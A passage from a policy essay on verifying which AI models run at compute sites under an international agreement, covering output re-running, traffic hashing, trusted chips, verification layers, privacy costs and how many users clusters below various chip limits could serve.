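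Even a correct computation may not match its repetition bit for bit, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, so an inspector who demanded a perfect match could accuse an honest operator. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips do not always add in the same order.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that tolerates small differences. A model usually picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the inspector's trusted copy uses the same seed, it should pick nearly the same tokens, and an operator who ran a different model would struggle to hide it. The inspector uses the answers themselves as evidence, so the check requires no extra work from the operator. Karvonen and colleagues have released software that adds it to vLLM, a common program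 for serving models. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is also feasible, for example if both sides use whole-number arithmetic, which avoids most rounding differences.

Re-running can confirm that declared answers came from the declared model, but it cannot reveal jobs that the operator did not declare. It also intrudes on privacy more than a power sensor does, because the operator has to keep users' conversations. A hospital group that would otherwise delete patients' questions at once would have to store them in case an inspector asked for a sample. Inspectors would not have to read the sampled conversations, because software can compare the answers inside the sealed cluster and report only whether they match.

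Some of this storage already happens. Ansari reports that OpenAI by default keeps logs for 30 days to monitor abuse, and that Google's standard period is 90 days. Some business customers, however, pay for services that keep nothing, and re-running would conflict with that promise. Baker and colleagues suggest five ways to reduce the problem:

- exempt customers with small amounts of data;
- let customers keep their own records;
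- delete records after a short period, perhaps days;
- encrypt records and store them in the customer's own country;
- keep only a random sample.

The exemption would probably help the hospital group most, but it would also make the check less precise. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running the model.

### Fingerprints of a cluster's traffic

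An operator could still omit jobs from its declaration or change the records later. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design meant to prevent both. A device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would compute hashes of the data passing through. A hash is a short string of characters that identifies the data. Anyone who has the data can compute the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct a conversation from the hash.

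The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data for as long as the agreement required. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where software would re-run the jobs. If the operator had altered a record, its hash would no longer match, and if the operator had left out a job, some hashes would not correspond to any declared job.

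Rival governments might each suspect the other of tampering with the device. The design therefore uses passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre so that both sides receive the same signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes are genuine, without either having to trust a processor the other controls.

Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of the traffic. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would give inspectors a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, whether the site handled a million conversations or a billion. About 320 checks would give them the same chance if the operator misreported one record in a hundred.

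The hashes show that a record is complete and unaltered, but not that the job was allowed. The device monitors the cluster's borders, so it would not detect an undeclared job whose results stayed inside. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that some information could still leave undetected until re-running becomes more exact, and that the design fails if the cluster has any other connection to the outside world.

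Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They designed the system for clusters of 100,000 chips or more. For users, the main burden is again storage, and they need more of it than with simple re-running. The operator cannot keep only a sample of its choice, because an inspector might ask about any hash.

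### Confirming which model is running

Hashes can also identify the exact version of a model, because correcting even a single weight changes the hash. The approval body would compute a hash of the weights it had approved. When an operator loaded a model into a protected area of a chip, the chip would compute the hash of those weights and sign it with a secret key. Inspectors would compare the signed hash with the list of approved models. They would learn which version was loaded but nothing about the people using it.

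The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. Ansari estimates that this method is two to three years from use. Google already sells cloud computers with the necessary protection, but none of the four providers in the survey offers it for ordinary requests to its AI models. The British government's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests using such technology in a pilot with Anthropic.

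The weakness is that Chinese inspectors would have to trust a signature produced by an American-designed chip, and American inspectors would have to trust one produced by a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand attack by a determined government. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in related Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

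A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would not depend on the chip, can show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights or the question. But Ansari finds that for the largest models these proofs are still orders of magnitude too slow and expensive for commercial use.

Re-running queries on a trusted copy of the model is the nearest practical substitute, since an answer from the wrong model would not fit the copy's predictions. Inspectors could avoid users' conversations by sending their own questions to the service, but Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might recognise the test. A sample of real conversations is therefore better evidence, and a government that cares about privacy has to decide whether the extra confidence justifies inspecting them.

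### Six layers of verification

None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to work out how states could combine them. Inspectors, they argue, have to confirm that declared jobs really ran as described, that those jobs obey the rules, that known sites run no large undeclared jobs and that no large sites are hidden. They propose six layers, each of which could in principle do all of this by itself:

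| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they run | Current features are probably too easy to break |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, for comparison with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors re-run jobs and check that these account for the power the chips used | Small jobs can fall within the margin of error |
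| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence for themselves | Other countries cannot easily check it |

An operator who defeats one layer may still be caught by another. For instance, an engineer who helped tamper with a sensor might report it. The three layers that depend on people need little new technology and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

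The human layers also do the least harm to users' privacy. An employee can tell inspectors that a company is serving an unapproved model without showing them a single conversation. But these layers are probably less effective when a company is running a model than when it is creating one. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists more than 1,200 contributors, whereas a few people can keep a finished model running. The study covers only large operations, so the medical chatbot could easily be too small for its methods.

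### What AI companies already have

Ansari's survey of September 2026 starts from the tools that AI companies already use. It covers 20 mechanisms for governing inference: six that monitor a service, seven that verify claims about it and seven that restrict it. For each mechanism, Ansari consulted academic papers and the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood in May 2026, then rated how soon the mechanism could be ready, on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, giving the same rating as Ansari on five and differing by one step on the other two.

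Fifteen of the 20 have a technical basis that at least one large company uses commercially:

- **Monitoring:** counting the tokens in each request; counting reasoning and reused text separately; recording which region handled a request; and linking requests to a customer's account.
- **Verification:** signing records of an agent's reasoning and use of tools; reporting the results of capability tests; recording the sources behind an answer; and showing a model's reasoning.
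- **Restriction:** controlling which customers have access; filtering answers; limiting where a model runs; limiting how much each customer uses; setting rules for agents' actions; isolating the tools that agents use; and suspending a service.

The rating means only that the technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, companies report their own test results, and nobody independently certifies them. Most of the 15 also help a company control its customers, whereas an inspector needs to control the company. The five mechanisms that are not ready include the only three that would give an outsider technical proof of which model produced an answer: protected areas on chips, zero-knowledge proofs and signed certificates for each answer.

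Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against four kinds of opponent (the model's developer, the operator that serves it, a user, and someone who modifies it) at three levels of skill and resources. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against an unskilled user. When the opponent was a highly capable state that operates the service itself, 17 were inadequate and only three gave partial protection: protected areas on chips, signed records of agents' activity, and limits on use. The mechanisms do poorly against such a state because nearly all of them depend on an honest operator, and a state with its own computers can produce whatever records it likes.

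This result counts against any plan to police a pool with the tools that cloud companies already have. But Ansari rated commercial services, not a site where foreign inspectors have physical access to the cables, so the result does not show that a pool would fail. Physical access would make up for some of the tools' limits, and Ansari also concludes that hardware controls and international agreements have to cover what these tools cannot. However, the methods designed for such a site, like the one by Cankaya and colleagues, are the least tested.

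### Rules about models and rules about use

If the technology matures, inspectors could enforce an approved-model list without reading conversations. For the medical chatbot, they would compare the hash of its weights with the list, and software would re-run a few answers in a sealed cluster. Patients would have to accept that the hospital group stored some of their questions for a while, though no official would need to see them.

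Enforcing a rule about how a model is used, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, probably requires a person or software to read what people write. The power use, hash of the weights and amount of traffic could be the same for a harmless answer and a dangerous one, so only the text would distinguish them. Account records might show that one customer asked an unusual number of questions, but not what the questions were about.

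Limits on a chatbot's tools, such as a ban on changing prescriptions, are easier to check. Inspectors could check the list of tools the operator had connected, without reading any conversations. They also wouldn't need to read conversations to check a limit on how much computing an agent may use. A government that wants to restrict dangerous uses with little loss of privacy should look for rules of this kind first.

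Reading prompts and answers is technically the easiest check, and the four companies in Ansari's survey already filter what their models produce. It also reveals by far the most about users, who tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions and often name themselves. Ansari considers this monitoring closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unresolved whether existing privacy laws, including the European Union's, would allow as much of it as effective enforcement needs.

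### Software that reports only violations

Supporters of rules about use may reply that software can monitor content and report only violations. Baker and colleagues describe tests that give only a pass or fail result, and they suggest that AI systems could eventually act as auditors because their memory can be erased afterwards. A patient is better off having a question read by a program that deletes it within a second than by an official.

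The reply is weaker when violations are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day and 10 of them involve a real attempt to make a weapon. The software catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Each day it would report nine real attempts and about 10,000 harmless conversations, many of them probably with doctors, students and novelists. Officials would have to investigate the reports to find the nine that mattered. Better software that wrongly flagged only one conversation in 100,000 would still report about 100 innocent people a day.

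Limiting a test's answer to one word protects a model's weights well, because nobody can steal 200 GB of numbers through a few yes-or-no answers. But even a "yes" can harm people if it confirms, for example, that a certain journalist asked about a certain minister. The operator could refuse such questions if it saw the tests in advance, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would also make it easier for the operator to cheat. A government could also quietly add political topics to the software's list, as it could with secret approval tests.

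An approval body could avoid most of these problems by never receiving reports about users. It could instead require a filter that blocks dangerous requests as a condition of approval, and inspectors could use the same method to confirm that the filter is running as they use to confirm the chatbot's identity. The filter would still scan every conversation, but no government would learn what anyone had asked.

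I think this is the best available compromise for a public chatbot. It replaces a rule about what people do with a rule about which software runs, and inspectors can check that with much less intrusion. But it only blocks requests. If a government also wants to find the people who make them, it needs their names and what they wrote, and no monitoring software can provide those while keeping the conversations private.

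## How much AI use would depend on approved sites

An approval body controls only the chips at declared sites, so its reach depends on the cluster size at which owners must declare. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets this limit at 16 H100-equivalents to catch secret training. But a cluster too small to train a powerful model can still serve a model to thousands of people.

### How many people 16 chips could serve

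Suppose a person gets ten answers a day from a chatbot, each 1,000 tokens (about 750 words, including any reasoning the model writes first). Suppose also that demand falls at night, so the chips run at half their capacity on average.

DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its eight-chip servers each produced 14,800 tokens a second in a large installation, where 18 servers generated the answers together and others processed the questions. At that rate, two servers at half load would produce about 1.3 million answers a day, enough for 128,000 people. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a much lower rate for servers working in pairs. In its test of DeepSeek's V3 model on H100 chips, nine servers working together each produced 22,282 tokens a second, 5.2 times as many as servers in pairs, which produced about 4,300 each. A pair running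 at half load would therefore serve about 37,000 people, and even in this test other machines processed the questions.

Tests from 2026 by the research firm SemiAnalysis include the processing of input text. They measure how many tokens a chip handles when each request contains 8,000 tokens and each answer 1,000. The table uses the results for answers delivered at 50 tokens a second, from *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, *Running GLM-5 on H200* and *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*. The last three columns show how many people 16 chips could serve at half load.

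| Model and chip | Tokens a second per chip | 4 answers a day | 10 answers a day | 100 answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, H100 | 74 | 1,400 | 570 | 57 |
| GLM-5, H200 | 572 | 11,000 | 4,400 | 440 |
| DeepSeek R1, H200 | 982 | 19,000 | 7,500 | 750 |
| gpt-oss-120b, H100 | 8,973 | 170,000 | 69,000 | 6,900 |

Sixteen H200 chips running R1 handle about 15,700 tokens a second, or 679 million in 12 hours of full use. At 9,000 tokens per request, that is about 75,000 answers a day. Shorter questions or slower answers would raise all these numbers. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second.

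R1 ran 13 times faster on the H200 than on the H100, probably because of memory. Its 671 billion weights take up about 671 GB, which is slightly more than eight H100s can hold but fits easily on eight H200s. A limit set in H100-equivalents doesn't reflect this difference, because an H200 calculates no faster than an H100 and so counts as one H100-equivalent.

Four answers a day is close to ordinary use. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that in mid-2025, 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 3.6 per user. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of that served a billion users, every 16 chips served about 19,000 people, which is similar to the R1 row, though those chips also handled images and business customers.

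An R1 service on 16 H200 chips could handle 20 questions a day from each of about 3,800 doctors and nurses. That could cover a hospital group, a university or a medium-sized company, but not a whole country.

### Models that run on private machines

Many useful models need far fewer than 16 chips. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion weights, which take up roughly 10 GB at half a byte each and fit in the memory of a good laptop. The larger gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100. vLLM's guide to the two models lists a Radeon workstation card as supported hardware.

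The medical chatbot built on Apertus would fit on two H100s, because its 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each. If the approval body stopped it from running near Zurich, the hospital group could run a copy on a small server in Accra without declaring anything.

A small cluster can also run much larger models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* explains how to serve it on eight GB200 chips or on H200s. Eight GB200s equal about 20 H100-equivalents, slightly over the draft's limit, but 16 H200s have more than enough memory for the model.

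Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

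Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Barry finds a lag of six to seven months for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

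These gaps apply when companies keep releasing new weights. But under the draft's training limits, people outside the pool would have only the weights they had already downloaded, plus small updates.

### What still needs large sites

A service with hundreds of millions of users is too large to run undetected on small clusters. OpenAI used half of its computing in 2025 to answer users, and that half would fill about 53,000 clusters of 16 chips.

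However, an operator could split a medium-sized service across small clusters, because its chips don't need to work in sync. Public AI's service for Apertus already comes close to this, because the GPU-hours set aside for it in September 2025 are enough to run about eight chips nonstop on each of its 20 clusters. The draft's ban on linking small clusters would stop a split service only if it covered software that just forwards each question to whichever cluster is free.

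Agents need more computing than chatbots. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a new test based on recordings of real coding agents. The median input is 140,000 tokens, about 17 times that of the chat test. Software can reuse most of its earlier work on that text but must keep the results in memory. Based on the chat test, 16 H200s running R1 could write about 35 answers at once, so they could support perhaps 35 agents working without a break, and fewer if the inputs were long. At that rate, the 1,200 agents involved in the Hugging Face incident would have needed about 550 chips. The smaller gpt-oss-120b could run the same number of agents on about 60 H100s, but it is much less capable.

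A single agent, then, can work for days on a small cluster, and only a large team of agents needs a large site. The choice of model matters more for a single long task. Mozilla reports that both open and closed models can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but closed models still lead on tasks of eight to 12 hours. Closed models run only where their owners allow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, which would move some everyday work out of the approval body's reach.

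### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world total of about 20 million. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI relies partly on analysts' estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips and leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves. The shares measure who owns the chips, not where they are or who rents them.

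The figures for countries are older and cover less. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the performance of known GPU clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. The essayist okhodjaev cites a Federal Reserve comparison that puts the European Union below 5 per cent, and notes that the underlying data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity.

Even with those gaps, the data suggest that an agreement between Washington and Beijing could bring most of the world's chips under inspection, and that most of the inspection work would involve a few large companies. But inspectors who found 99 per cent of the chips could still miss a large part of everyday AI use. If 1 per cent of the world's capacity, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, stayed in undeclared clusters, it could serve about 235 million people at OpenAI's rate of users per chip.

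### Where to set the limit

The next table shows how many people a single cluster just below each of four possible limits could serve, assuming each person gets ten answers a day and the cluster runs at half load. The figures scale up measurements for 16 chips, so they probably understate how many people the largest clusters could serve.

| Limit in H100-equivalents | Cost of that many H100s in 2025 | DeepSeek R1 on H200s | gpt-oss-120b on H100s |
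|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $31 million | 470,000 people | 4.3 million people |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 47,000 people | 430,000 people |
| 16 | $500,000 | 7,500 people | 69,000 people |
| 1 | $31,000 | Model does not fit | 4,300 people |

A limit of 1,000 chips would exempt most hospitals, universities and start-ups. It would also exempt services with hundreds of thousands of users, and a hacking group with $10 million could run several hundred agents without approval. A limit of 16 would cover most of this use, but many small organisations would also need approval. At one chip, a company with a single AI server would need approval, and any lower limit would soon cover gaming computers and laptops.

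Enforcement gets harder as the size limit falls. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls a cluster of about eight H100-equivalents effectively undetectable, because no known method would find all of them. The owners who declared such clusters would mostly be law-abiding. To find the rest, governments would have to search private premises or require chips with built-in reporting, which would also subject people who had never run a dangerous model to surveillance.

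As technology improves, any fixed limit allows more AI use. According to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, Nvidia's newer B200 chip handles 44,489 tokens a second with gpt-oss-120b, about five times as many as the H100. A B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents, so the draft would allow seven of them, which could serve about twice as many people as 16 H100s.

Better algorithms could have a larger effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If the computing needed to run a model fell at the same rate, the approval body would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to 0.6 after three years to keep the number of users outside approved sites the same. The draft's bans on research and large training runs would slow this trend, though it is unclear whether they cover better software for running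 existing models.

The limits for declaring chips and approving models can differ. Governments could require owners to declare clusters above 16 chips so that inspectors can look for secret training, but require approval only for models that run on more than, say, 1,000. Small organisations would still face inspections, but nobody would decide which models they may use. The operator of a capable agent on 500 chips would also escape review.

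### What partial coverage would change

Most people would notice little difference between partial and complete coverage, because they use AI through a few very large services. A student who wants a model the approval body has refused could run a smaller one on a laptop. This gives some protection against censorship, but only to people who know how to do it and can afford the hardware. A start-up could find its first customers without permission, but would have to apply once it needed more than 16 chips. Ghana could run the medical chatbot for its clinics on its own server, but would need declared sites for a chatbot the whole country could use. The objections about speech, competition and sovereignty therefore still mostly apply.

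The safety case is weakened more, because many of the most dangerous users need little computing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A criminal doing this would not need the computing required to serve a million customers. The people best able to avoid approval would be those with technical skill and a reason to hide. Lowering the limit from 1,000 chips to 16 would burden many hospitals and universities without stopping a hacker who needs only eight.

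Approval would still help against dangers that come from the newest closed models or from large amounts of compute. If training remained legal, keeping a closed hacking model off large sites might give defenders about six months to fix software before an open-weight model caught up. Strict training limits could make the delay much longer. A pool could also prevent anyone from running tens of thousands of capable agents together, which matters if the main fear is automated AI research or a superintelligence that emerges from many copies working at once. A high chip limit would be enough for both purposes. Preventing a lone terrorist from getting help from a model would require other protections, such as controls on releasing weights and screening of synthetic DNA orders, because no practical chip limit would reach that person's computer.
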